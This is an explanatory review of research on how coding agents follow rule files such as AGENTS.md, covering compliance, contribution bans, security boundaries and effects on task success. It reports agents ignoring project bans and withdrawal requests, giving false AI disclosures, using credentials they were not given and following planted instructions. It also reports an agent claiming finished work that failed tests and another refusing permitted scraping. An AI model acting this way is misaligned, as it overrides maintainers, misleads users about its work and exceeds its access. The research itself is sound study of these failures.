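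The written rules in the web-service tests included both the requirement and its priority. The rule about IDs ended, "This instruction takes precedence over the ID representations used by existing handlers," so the agent knows to follow the rule over examples that contradict it. A code example alone shows another way to write the endpoint, but the agent still has to guess which way the user prefers.

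Agents don't seem to need the statement of priority, though. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* describes an experiment with 40 small Python projects. Their rule files contained plain instructions, such as to report messages with `print()`, that the existing code consistently contradicted. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code introduces rule files with a general statement that they override default behaviour. Codex adds no such statement, yet it followed the file more often, in 93.9% of its choices.

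Claude Code pointed out the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, but 86.2% of its choices in those runs still followed the file. Mohammadi and colleagues also found that agents followed a written standard over contradictory code in all 39 of their trials, even when the standard called for worse code.

The paper on the Python experiment attributes this to the harness, which gives the model the rule file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that commands hidden in a web page or file can't take over the agent.

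To test this explanation, the researchers added one sentence to the user's personal rule file that gave existing code priority over documentation. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. The result fits their explanation, but it mainly shows that agents will follow an explicit order of priority. A more direct test would deliver the same project rule once as an instruction and once as tool output.

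### Choosing an option and adding a step

These results seem hard to reconcile with the much lower compliance rates that Voria and colleagues found in real commits. The rates may differ partly because Zhu and colleagues tested one precise rule that the harness had loaded and that was sure to apply to the task.

But McMillan's rule about `// @tracked` was also precise, loaded into context and applicable to the task. Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code followed the rule file in all 30 of its runs on the small web service, yet added the comment McMillan's rule required to only about two-thirds of functions. Neither the model nor the clarity of the rule is likely to explain such a large difference.

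Repetition probably explains some of the gap. Each of Zhu and colleagues' runs involved one new endpoint, while McMillan's larger tasks involved about 16 functions. On the two tasks with about one function, agents added McMillan's comment 83 to 84% of the time, which accounts for roughly half the gap.

The rest may come from what each rule requires. An endpoint that returns an ID has to return it in some form, so the rule only settles a choice the agent must make anyway. Writing a sidebar doesn't require an audit comment, so the agent has to remember to add one each time, and the code works equally well without it. No experiment has tested this explanation by comparing the two kinds of rule in the same sessions.

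Wen and colleagues found a pattern broadly consistent with this. Agents almost always followed rules about where to put a file or which character encoding to use, both of which they have to decide whenever they create a file. They did much worse on rules that required coordinating several steps or keeping a style consistent across the whole project.

If the explanation is right, "Use named exports" and "Install packages with pnpm, not npm" should be among the easier rules to follow in the five-line example, because an agent that exports a function or installs a package has to choose how to do it. "Run the tests before saying a task is done" would be more likely to be missed, because the agent can write all the code and report success without having to decide whether to run them.

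## Do agents obey rules that tell them to stop, decline or hand over?

Agents seldom obey such rules when doing so would leave the user's task unfinished. In a July 2026 test, four agents almost never declined to contribute to real projects that banned AI contributions, even when AGENTS.md quoted the ban. Agents do stop in some other situations, such as when a service refuses a request, but they often do so even without a rule file. Both findings come from small samples.

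### How restraint rules differ from rules that add a step

An agent that follows "Run the tests before saying a task is done" still delivers what the user asked for, only a little later. Restraint rules limit what the agent may do, and their effect on the user's request varies. An agent can usually obey "Never edit files in db/migrations" by fixing the bug another way. "Ask a maintainer before adding a dependency" pauses the task until somebody answers. If a project accepts no AI-written code, an agent that obeys the rule doesn't deliver a contribution at all.

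In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) classified 281 AI contribution policies from popular open-source projects and organisations. They found that 14.9% forbid AI in code contributions, while 83.3% permit or encourage it. But 67.3% require a high level of human involvement, such as having a person review, understand or test the change, so an agent working under those policies should leave part of the work to a person.

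Most of these policies are in files that harnesses don't normally load. Of the 245 repositories in the main sample, 228 had an AI policy in their contribution guidelines and only 34 had one in an agent's rule file, such as AGENTS.md. The 34 is probably an undercount, because Hora and colleagues checked only the rule files that contained the word "policy".

### Testing four kinds of contribution rule

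For *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou collected 455 written rules from 102 open-source communities. They used them to build a benchmark, RepoComplianceBench, with four kinds of rule:

- **Decline.** The project doesn't accept AI-generated contributions.
- **Disclose.** The contributor must say that AI helped.
- **Verify.** The contributor must run certain checks before submitting.
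- **Hand over.** A person must do a particular step, such as opening the pull request.

The benchmark has 106 issues from 49 repositories, and each issue tests one rule. The researchers chose simple problems and made sure that the rule was already in the project's files before the real fix. The runs used isolated copies of the projects, so instead of submitting its work, the agent had to commit its fix and write a pull-request description.

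Each agent first worked on the unmodified project. The researchers then repeated most of the tasks after adding to AGENTS.md either a one-sentence reminder that the project had an AI policy or the relevant rule, quoted word for word. A one-line CLAUDE.md imported the text, so every harness loaded it.

An agent passed a "decline" test only if it said it was declining because the project didn't accept AI contributions. Producing no contribution wasn't enough, since the agent might have failed to solve the issue or abandoned it, as GPT-5.3-Codex did in all 19 runs where it produced none.

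In the unmodified projects, agents opened the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 runs, or 3.5%. That count leaves out 19 issues whose rule was already in a file that harnesses load automatically. Agents broke the rule in 248 of the 347 runs, and in 242 of those they had never opened the policy file. Nearly all of these failures therefore show that agents don't look for contribution rules, and are little evidence of whether agents would obey one they had read.

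The runs with the quoted rule are a better test of a rule file. The table compares them with the runs in the unmodified projects. The totals differ because the researchers excluded runs with technical failures and runs in which the agent had found the real fix.

| Rule | AGENTS.md | DeepSeek V4 Pro (OpenCode) | GPT-5.3-Codex (Codex) | GPT-5.5 (Codex) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Claude Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
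| Decline | Unmodified | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Decline | Rule quoted | 0 of 27 | 0 of 29 | 3 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Disclose | Unmodified | 7 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Disclose | Rule quoted | 6 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Verify | Unmodified | 14 of 26 | 1 of 25 | 23 of 25 | 11 of 26 |
| Verify | Rule quoted | 12 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 23 of 25 | 11 of 26 |
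| Hand over | Unmodified | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 10 |

Quoting the ban had almost no effect. Three of the four agents still never declined, and GPT-5.5 declined in only 3 of 30 runs. But quoting the disclosure rule raised disclosure to between 60% and 77% for every agent except DeepSeek.

Quoting the verification rule made no difference, although this rule, like the disclosure rule, adds a step to the task. GPT-5.5 ran the required checks in 92% of runs with or without the quotation, while GPT-5.3-Codex hardly ever ran them. So agents don't reliably follow a rule just because it lets them finish the task. Disclosure may be easier because the agent already has to write a pull-request description and only needs to add a line to it.

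Some disclosures were also false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as Claude, and some agents ticked a box stating that no AI had been involved. The researchers counted a false disclosure as a violation.

No agent left a reserved step to a person, but there were only nine or ten usable runs per agent. The run counts imply that nearly all of these came from the 19 issues whose rule was already in an auto-loaded file, because the other three kinds of rule account for at least 86 of the remaining 87 issues. So the agents had probably received most of these rules and did the step anyway. Claude Code may be an exception, since it didn't yet read AGENTS.md by itself in July 2026.

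### The effect of one correction

When an agent broke a rule in an unmodified project, the researchers followed up in the same session with one message that named the rule and asked the agent to correct its submission. The next table shows the results. For disclosure and verification, the percentages also include runs that complied from the start.

| Rule | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
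|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose | 81% | 55% | 96% | 97% |
| Verify | 97% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Decline | 4 of 27 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Hand over | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 10 |

GPT-5.3-Codex went from almost never running the checks to running them every time. Its disclosure rate stayed low because it often named the wrong company. But all four agents kept most of the contributions the projects had banned, and GPT-5.5 kept all of them.

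Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions that extend their work and resist those that undo it. This fits the correction results well, but it doesn't explain why agents ignored a ban quoted in AGENTS.md, because they had that text before they wrote any code and had nothing to undo. The researchers suggest that agents ignored the ban because training may never reward them for stopping, but they didn't test this.

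*Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) offers some support for the idea that agents have trouble stopping while a user keeps asking for more. In its tests, users repeatedly asked agents to improve code that needed no changes. Agents sometimes said that they would stop and then edited the code in the same turn. On one set of programs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in 36.0% of the turns in which it said it would stop, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 24.3%. Opus 4.8 was the quickest to say that the code was good enough, after about three turns on average, but it then made more edits than any other model as the requests continued. The tests involved no project rules, so the agents were failing to follow their own judgement.

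Yang and colleagues also argue, on thin evidence, that stronger models resist withdrawal more. GPT-5.5 withdrew in 0 of 30 runs and GPT-5.3-Codex in 2 of 30, a gap that could easily be chance. GPT-5.5 was also the only model that ever declined when AGENTS.md quoted the ban.

The small number of runs limits the other results too. If an agent really declined 11.6% of the time, it would still have a small chance of never declining in 30 runs:

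(1 − 0.116)³⁰ ≈ 0.025

Using the usual 95% interval, the researchers put the upper limit on the true rate at 11.6% for a result of 0 of 30. For 0 of 9, the upper limit is 33.6%. By the same method, GPT-5.5's 3 of 30 could reflect a true rate of about 2% to 27%. The results rule out an agent that usually respects a quoted ban, but not one that occasionally does. For handing over, even a rate of one in four would fit the data.

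### Whose instruction should the agent follow?

Where the "decline" rows show a zero, the agents broke the project's rule but obeyed the user, who had asked for a contribution that the project had said it didn't want. An agent can't fully satisfy both, and its developer may well intend it to follow the user.

Published guidance supports this reading. The AGENTS.md website says that "explicit user chat prompts override everything", including the rule file. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives no authority by default to text that a model reads through its tools. But a user who asks for a feature implicitly lends some authority to the project's AGENTS.md and README. On this view, maintainers have no direct authority over the agent, and their rules count because the user would want the agent to follow them.

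This is a strong objection to treating the zeros as a simple failure, but it doesn't justify everything the agents did. A user who asks for a bug fix may not know about the ban and may not want to break it, especially since some projects block people who submit unwanted AI work. Under the same Model Spec, the model should ask for clarification when following an instruction could have serious side effects. In other uncertain cases, it should make its best guess and "loudly call out" the assumption in its final answer. An agent could help the user by fixing the bug, explaining the ban and letting the user decide whether to submit the fix.

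Warning the user and then completing the contribution would also be compatible with most bans. A project that refuses AI contributions controls what it merges, but open-source licences generally let people change their own copies. The benchmark's pass-or-fail score counts this response as a failure, so it can't distinguish agents that ignored the ban from agents that noticed it and deferred to the user.

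The correction weakens the objection because it was a direct request to withdraw the work, and the agents still mostly kept the work. They might have given the original request more weight, but those that kept the work were not simply following the latest instruction. Agents also don't always put the user first. In the style conflicts that Huang and colleagues tested, agents followed user messages and project files equally often.

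The same conflict arises outside programming. In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt asked agents to collect data automatically from 1,626 popular websites that prohibit this. Most agents complied with the prohibition less than 5% of the time, and rates stayed low even when an agent had checked the site's terms. A comparison group of 180 people complied about as rarely.

Agents did refuse in other cases, often wrongly. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to collect data from 98.8% of the sites that allowed it. Training agents to decline more often could therefore make them reject legitimate work without making them better at recognising a real ban.

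Whether the user's request or the project's ban should take priority makes little practical difference to a maintainer, who isn't present in the session and can't see what the user asked for. An agent will probably never open the contribution guidelines to find a ban there. When the ban was in AGENTS.md, the agents in this test almost always produced a contribution anyway or failed for an unrelated reason. A ban in a rule file can still tell human contributors what the project wants, but it won't keep AI-written pull requests away.

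Many maintainers already act after the pull request arrives. Hora and colleagues found 188 countermeasures against low-quality AI contributions in the policies they read. Of these, 48.4% were closing pull requests and 20.8% were banning or blocking users. Another 13.8% disallowed fully autonomous agents, a restraint rule that someone still has to enforce.

### Rules at security boundaries

RepoComplianceBench tested models that are no longer current, and its rules protected a community's wishes more than security. Dhuri's *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, from November 2026, used newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex. It ran a different test of whether a rule file keeps agents from doing what it forbids. Dhuri preregistered the study, publishing the hypotheses and archiving the analysis code before the main run.

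Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model each worked on small projects that contained one of four temptations to cross a boundary. In some runs the agent had no rule file, in some it had a one-page file with a rule about that boundary, and in others it had a neutral file of similar length without such a rule. Each combination had 15 runs.

Dhuri also built a gate, a software filter that blocked and recorded any forbidden request to the simulated service. Dhuri planned to run the first two groups both with and without the gate, but a mistake in the launch script kept it on for all their runs at three of the four boundaries. The neutral-file group ran without the gate.

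| Boundary | No file | Rule file | Neutral file, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A service refuses a request, and the project documents another route but marks it as not for use | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| A destructive action would be a shortcut | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Material the agent reads contains a planted instruction | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| The project recommends an invented outside package (no gate in any group) | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

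The first three rows show the number of runs in which the agent made a forbidden request, whether or not it succeeded. The last row shows the number in which it added the package. Behind the gate, agents made a forbidden request in 3 of 45 runs without a rule file and 2 of 45 with one. All five runs used OpenCode with DeepSeek, and the gate blocked every forbidden request.

These numbers are too small to show whether the rule file made a difference. Dhuri had required at least 20 runs per group for any verdict, and no boundary had that many. The script error was also a problem, because the study was meant to measure how often agents crossed a boundary when nothing stopped them. The gate also removed the planted instruction from one of the five projects in that test, so some agents never had the chance to follow or ignore it.

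One result hints at an effect. In all five runs at the destructive boundary without a rule file, OpenCode used an access credential that it had found in the project and hadn't been given for the task. With the file, no such credential reached the service, although the gate blocked one attempt. Dhuri considers five runs per group too few to prove anything and plans a larger study without the gate.

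The agents often stopped without being told to. When the service refused a request, they stopped and reported the problem in all 30 runs of the first two groups, with or without the rule file. Before the destructive action, they asked a person for confirmation in 11 of 15 runs without the file and 8 of 15 with it.

Agents can therefore hand a decision to a person, even though they never did so unaided in RepoComplianceBench. At least two differences between the situations could explain this. A refused request gets in the way of the task, while a contribution rule leaves the agent free to finish. Developers may also train models to be careful about destructive actions in particular. Neither study distinguishes between these explanations, but under either one, agents would stop by default and the rule file would add little.

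### An agent that put a rule above the task

In the same study, Codex had the opposite problem. Dhuri gave four agents small programming tasks and scored them with hidden tests. Codex passed 99.0% of the tests without a rule file and 67.7% with one. It passed 100% with the neutral file, so the drop wasn't caused by having extra text in the context. The other three agents, including Gemini CLI, each changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

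Two lines in the rule file conflicted. One required agents to implement exactly what each task specified, and the other required a unique key for any operation a caller might retry. Such a key lets a program recognise a repeated request so that, for example, a customer who clicks "pay" twice is charged only once.

Codex made the program require the key in places where the task hadn't mentioned it. The hidden tests never supplied a key, so the program rejected their requests. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex reported that the task was complete while the program failed more than half of the hidden tests. Codex's own tests passed because it had written them to include the key.

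Codex's interpretation was defensible. The rule file also included an instruction to choose the strictest reading of an ambiguous requirement, and Dhuri, who wrote both the file and the tests, hadn't planned the conflict. The size of the drop is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 11 to 53 points. The drop came from six of twelve small projects, each run once, and a single misreading could make most of a project's tests fail.

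The result shows that an agent doesn't always put the user's task ahead of a rule. GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex followed a general rule even though it changed what the user had asked for, whereas GPT-5.5 in Codex kept every contribution that a project had asked it to withdraw. The models and tests differ, but the two rules also demanded different things. GPT-6.1 Sol could add the key and still report a finished program, but GPT-5.5 would have had nothing to deliver if it had obeyed the ban.

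## Do rule files improve the agent's work?

Rule files make an agent's work fit a project's conventions better, but experiments haven't shown that they help agents solve more tasks. In the largest experiment, success rates didn't change significantly and costs rose by about a fifth. In another, agents finished faster with a rule file, but the researchers didn't measure whether the code worked.

A rule file could improve three separate things: whether the agent solves the task, how much time, money and tokens it uses, and whether its work follows the project's conventions. Suppose an agent fixes a bug in the project with the five-line rule file. Researchers usually check that the bug is gone by running tests that the agent hasn't seen. The work follows the conventions if the agent also installed packages with pnpm, used named exports and kept to the other rules. A fix can pass every test even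 if the agent used npm instead and left behind a lockfile that a maintainer has to delete.

Newer models have replaced every model tested in the success and cost experiments described here, so the results apply to agents from 2025 and the first half of 2026.

### Success with and without a file

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on two sets of Python tasks. The first, SWE-bench Lite, has 300 tasks from 11 popular projects without developer-written rule files. The researchers built the second, which has 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written such files.

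Each agent tried each task once without a rule file and once with a file that a model had written using the vendor's recommended command, such as `/init`. On the new tasks, each agent also tried once with the developers' own file. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model and harness | SWE-bench Lite, no file | SWE-bench Lite, machine-written | New tasks, no file | New tasks, machine-written | New tasks, developer-written |
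|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 59.9% | 58.7% | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2, Codex | 56.6% | 54.4% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini, Codex | 47.7% | 47.6% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder, Qwen Code | 31.1% | 32.4% | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 48.8% | 48.3% | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Machine-written files slightly lowered the average success rate on both sets of tasks. Developer-written files raised it by 2.4 points, or 13 more solved tasks in 552 attempts. Neither effect was statistically significant. On the new tasks, each model's success rate has a standard error of about four points, so even Sonnet 4.5's drop of 2.9 points could easily be chance.

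*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists three possible reasons for a result like this. The average effect may be small, the files may help on some tasks and hurt on others, or the experiment may be too small to detect the effect. The results in the table are compatible with all three.

The new tasks may also have given rule files less chance to help. Many of the original pull requests had poor descriptions, so a model rewrote them in detail and specified the expected behaviour. When the researchers rewrote the SWE-bench Lite descriptions in the same way, GPT-5.2's success rate without a rule file rose from 57.0% to 70.8%. Developers often give agents much vaguer requests, and a rule file might supply some of the details those requests leave out.

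### Why costs rose

Machine-written files raised the average cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks. Developer-written files raised it by about 19%. The paper calls 19% the maximum, but that number matches the increase in the average across all four models, and the paper's figures show GPT-5.2's cost rising 42%, from $0.38 to $0.54 per task. The increases in cost were statistically significant, unlike the changes in success.

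Agents with a rule file ran more tests, searched and read more files, and used more of the project's own tools. For example, they used the Python package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. So agents ignoring the files can't explain why they didn't succeed more often.

GPT-5.2 used 20% more reasoning tokens with developer-written files than without them, while GPT-5.1 mini used only 2% more. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that unnecessary requirements in the files make tasks harder.

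To see which instructions caused the extra cost, the researchers removed one type of content at a time from the machine-written files and ran GPT-5.2 again. Removing the testing instructions cut costs by 16% on SWE-bench Lite and 21% on the new tasks, without a significant change in success. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) criticizes the study for not identifying which kinds of instruction cause the harm, and this experiment partly addresses that criticism.

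Descriptions of the codebase didn't help agents find the right place to work. Agents with a rule file generally took at least as many steps to reach a file that the real fix had changed as agents without one. GPT-5.1 mini took significantly more because it searched for the rule file and reread it, sometimes repeatedly, even though the harness had already loaded it.

These descriptions may mostly repeat what the project already documents. When the researchers deleted all other documentation from the new projects, machine-written files raised success by 2.7% on average across the three agents they tested, which didn't include Claude Code. A machine-written file may be more useful in a project with no README or documentation folder.

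### Why accounts of the study differ

Gloaguen and colleagues changed their main conclusion between versions of the study. In the abstract of the first version, from 13 February 2026, they wrote that rule files "tend to reduce task success rates". Their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICLR instead reports "no improvement", and in the latest version they conclude that the files don't improve performance.

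The conclusion about developer-written files changed less. Both versions report a marginal gain, but the latest one adds that it wasn't statistically significant. The first version gives the gain as 4%. This is probably the same result as the increase from 59.6% to 62.0%, which is 2.4 percentage points, or about 4% of the starting rate.

Many readers know only the first version. InfoQ's *New Research Reassesses the Value of AGENTS.md Files for AI Coding* (2026) gives that version's figures of 4% and minus 3%. It also wrongly lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet as one of the models, when the researchers used Sonnet 4.5. In October 2026, *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* still described the files as generally reducing success.

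### An experiment in which agents finished faster

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* that an AGENTS.md file made Codex faster. They took 124 merged pull requests from 10 projects, restored the project to its state before each one, and asked Codex, running gpt-5.2-codex, to make the same change with and without the file.

| Measure, median per task | Without AGENTS.md | With AGENTS.md | Change |
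|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 98.6 seconds | 70.3 seconds | −28.6% |
| Output tokens | 2,925 | 2,440 | −16.6% |
| Input tokens | 116,609 | 120,587 | +3.4% |

Only the changes in running time and output tokens were statistically significant. The often-quoted 16.6% saving is in output tokens, which were a small fraction of the tokens the model processed. Users normally pay for input tokens too, so this saving doesn't make a task 16.6% cheaper.

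Lulla and colleagues also didn't test whether the code was correct. They inspected 50 results to make sure the agent had made a real attempt. An agent can save time by working more efficiently or by skipping a necessary check, and this experiment doesn't show which happened. So its results don't conflict with the finding that rule files have no clear effect on success.

The results on token use are harder to reconcile. Gloaguen and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 in Codex used more reasoning tokens with a rule file, while Lulla and colleagues found that a closely related model in the same harness produced fewer output tokens with one. Reasoning tokens normally count as output, so the teams' different measures don't fully explain the conflict.

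Differences in the tasks and rule files may explain more. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of up to 100 lines in at most five files, while the real fixes in Gloaguen and colleagues' new tasks averaged 119 lines and sometimes exceeded a thousand. Lulla and colleagues also kept only rule files that covered the project's conventions, structure and purpose. They suggest that such files spare the agent some exploration, which might matter more when the edit is small. Neither study tested this by varying the size of the task or the contents of the developers' files.

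### A later test with fewer tasks

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, measured both success and time with somewhat newer models. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 53.3% of its attempts without a rule file and 55.6% with one. Codex with GPT-5.5 succeeded in 58.8% without one and 56.9% with one.

Khatri used only 15 tasks for Claude Code and 17 for Codex, with three attempts per condition. Khatri calculates that a design with 17 tasks would detect a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. These results therefore add little evidence against a modest benefit.

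Khatri examined attempts that failed only a few tests and found that the agents had usually made a programming mistake. In one case, an agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but instead wrote code that tried again after a failure. A typical rule file wouldn't have included instructions for this. This may explain why rule files seldom turn a failure into a success, although Khatri looked at only a handful of cases.

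One rule file did seem to save time. In opshin, a compiler project, the file warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in its context, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the average time fell from about 45 minutes to 34. The comparison covered at most five tasks, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. But the agent would otherwise have to learn that the tests are slow by running them, so the warning gives it useful information in very little text.

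Khatri also proposes that Lulla et al. and Gloaguen et al. disagree because one team tested Codex and the other tested Claude. This can't be right as stated, because only one of the four models that Gloaguen et al. tested was a Claude model, and two others ran in Codex.

### Random rules and prohibitions

If rule files help at all, the gain might depend little on the rules' content. In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code with Opus 4.6 on 58 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They chose tasks that the agent had solved in one or two of three trial runs, since rules can't make much difference to tasks it always or never solves.

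| Rule file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Curated best practices | 63.8% |
| Three files drawn at random from public projects | 63.8% |
| Popular public rules | 60.3% |
| Rules for a different kind of programming | 58.6% |
| Rules for the same kind of programming | 56.9% |
| Popular rules with the sentences shuffled | 56.9% |
| Unconverted CLAUDE.md files | 56.9% |

Agents did as well with random rules as with curated ones, and better with any set of rules than with none. Zhang and colleagues suggest that instructions that look relevant make the model more careful, whatever their content.

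None of the seven sets differed significantly from the baseline when tested separately. The researchers rely instead on the fact that all seven did better. If rules had no effect and each set had an independent 50% chance of beating the baseline, the probability of this would be:

0.5⁷ ≈ 0.008

But the comparisons aren't independent, because all seven use the same 58 runs without rules. If the agent happened to do badly in those runs, every set of rules would look helpful.

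Random and curated rules may have performed similarly because neither had much effect. In a second experiment on the same tasks, the agent solved 60.3% without rules, averaged over three rounds. The curated and random sets would have beaten that baseline by only 3.5 points, and no other set would have beaten it. On a subset of 35 tasks, the agent solved 65.7% with 18 curated rules and between 68.6% and 74.3% without any.

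Even if the original gain were real, it would be small across the whole benchmark. An improvement of 13.8 points on 58 tasks means eight more solved tasks, or 1.6% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. The experiments also left out project-specific rules, which made up 64.9% of the rules the researchers had collected from GitHub, so they don't show that a project's own rules are interchangeable with random ones.

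In another experiment, the researchers removed each of the 18 curated rules, one at a time. Removing any one of three rules, all prohibitions such as "Do not refactor unrelated code", lowered success by more than five points. Removing any one of four others, all positive instructions such as to follow the existing code style, raised it by more than five points. Removing any of the other 11 made little difference.

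With 35 tasks, a change of two solved tasks is enough to pass the five-point threshold. When the researchers raised the threshold to ten points, the pattern was no longer statistically significant. Removing the rule against refactoring unrelated code gave the strongest single result, a 20-point drop in the solve rate, but that drop wouldn't be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing 18 rules.

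Another test suggests the opposite. The researchers gave the agent one rule at a time on 17 tasks that it usually solved. The agent failed four of them with the rule against installing new dependencies, one of the three "helpful" prohibitions, and no other rule led to more failures. But it failed about two without any rules, so this result is also weak.

The advice to prefer prohibitions therefore has little support so far. It may also suit bug fixing better than other work, because a small, focused patch is usually enough to pass the tests. A rule against refactoring would be less useful to a developer who wants an agent to reorganise old code.

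### Merge rates in real projects

Maintainers decide whether to merge a pull request, so the merge rate reflects more than whether the code passes tests. *Toward Instructions-as-Code* (Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) compared 15,549 agent pull requests from 148 projects before and after each project added its first instruction file. None of the pull requests is from after December 2025.

The merge rate rose by at least 20% in 41 projects (27.7%) and fell by at least 20% in 39 (26.4%). These are relative changes, so a rise from 50% to 60% counts as a 20% increase. Including smaller changes, the rate rose in 65 projects, fell in 76 and stayed the same in seven.

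A project could be included with only five pull requests on each side. If it merged four of the first five and three of the next five, a difference of one pull request lowered its merge rate by 25%. Some of the large changes in both directions are probably due to chance.

The study also had no comparison group of projects that never added a file. A project's merge rate can change because its agent gets a new model, its developers assign harder tasks or its maintainers become stricter. Rising and falling rates are therefore weak evidence that the file helped some projects and harmed others.

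Reviewing didn't clearly become easier either. Among the 99 projects with enough merged pull requests to compare, merging took significantly longer in 13 and less time in 8. The number of comments rose significantly in 15 and fell in 8. More discussion could mean that the agents' work had more problems, or that developers had started giving the agents more ambitious tasks.

The median instruction file was 976 words long in projects whose merge rate rose by at least 20%, and 569 words in projects where it fell by at least 20%. Arabat and Sayagh therefore recommend more elaborate files. But teams that write detailed files may also choose tasks more carefully or supervise their agents more closely. In a controlled experiment, Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear relationship between file length and success.

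### What success rates miss

Most of these experiments count a task as solved if the code passes the tests, which seldom check a project's conventions. Dang and colleagues found that agents' working patches often broke project policies. In one experiment by Zhu and colleagues, agents adopted a new convention only when given guidance, but 238 of the 240 runs passed the hidden tests. The test results alone would have shown almost no benefit from the written rule.

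In *TellOnce* (2026), agents satisfied 31.6% of users' applicable preferences without rules and 55.0% when the harness gave them the full set in writing. This improvement is much larger than any average effect on task success in the experiments above.

Test scores sometimes change when an agent has a rule file, though. One of the four agents tested in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* scored about a third lower on hidden tests with a rule file than without one.

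A rule file can also help people directly, which experiments on agents would not measure. A developer quoted by InfoQ said that writing a CLAUDE.md had forced them to write down explanations of unusual code that had previously been only in their head, and that this also helped new colleagues.

A rule file can be worth its cost even if the agent solves no more tasks than before, because it can save reviewers time. In the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, developer-written files added about $0.15 per task with Sonnet 4.5. If a reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, that equals nine seconds of review. A single rule that prevents one two-minute correction in every ten tasks saves an average of 12 seconds per task, which more than covers the cost of the whole file.

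## Why do people treat a committed rule file as enforced policy?

A rule file can be useful even if the agent sometimes breaks a rule, provided nobody has dropped another safeguard because the rule exists. Some developers do seem to rely on rule files that heavily, although the evidence is indirect and doesn't show how many. The mistake is understandable because rule files look like configuration, vendors describe them partly in words that suggest enforcement, and agents follow many simple rules nearly every time.

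### What the belief claims

The belief is that once a developer has committed a rule and the harness has loaded it, the agent can't or won't break it.

The claim that an agent "can't" break a rule is false, because the harness doesn't compare the agent's actions with the text of the rules. The claim that it "won't" is a prediction about the model's choices, and it can be nearly true for one rule and badly wrong for the next one in the same file.

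A weaker view, which is easy to defend, is that a rule file is policy in the way a staff handbook is. A handbook sets out what the employer expects, but employees can break it, so a shop whose handbook prohibits theft still locks the till. A rule file can likewise settle what counts as acceptable work. If the file requires pnpm, a maintainer can point to that line and reject a pull request that adds an npm lockfile, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

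The comparison to workplace rules slightly overstates how binding rule files are. Unlike an employee, an agent that breaks a rule has no job to lose, and it starts the next session with no memory of the correction unless someone has written it down.

The precautions a team skips because of a rule are a good sign of whether it treats the rule as enforced. Suppose two teams both have the line "Never edit files in db/migrations" in their rule files. One still checks for changes to that folder before merging. The other lets the agent work overnight and merges the result without looking, because the file prohibits such edits. The second team is treating the rule as enforced, even if its members would agree that a model can make mistakes.

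### Signs that people hold it

None of the following evidence comes from surveying developers on whether they expect an agent to obey every loaded rule. Cai and colleagues did survey developers, but they asked how important the developers considered different rules.

The most relevant statement comes from a vendor, Cursor, which writes that some teams use its enforced rules "as part of internal compliance workflows". Cursor doesn't say how many teams do this or describe the workflows, and some of those teams may also have other checks. A guide to Claude Code by nikiforovall recommends the organisation-wide CLAUDE.md for "Mandatory rules that apply to all developers and projects". This wording is also ambiguous, since a handbook can contain mandatory rules too.

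*Hooks for the non-negotiables*, a page of tips for Claude Code users, claims that most teams take a few weeks to realize that CLAUDE.md is advisory. If so, many teams start out believing the file is enforced and learn otherwise through experience, but the page cites no survey. It also gives a compliance rate of about 80%, which shouldn't be treated as a measurement because the page describes it as a number that circulates among users.

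A team may know that a written rule is weaker than a hook and still never get round to writing the hook. In *Agent Hooks*, nader argues that developers underuse hooks because teams usually start by adding more instructions to the prompt, which are easier to see. Adding a sentence also takes less effort than writing and maintaining a script.

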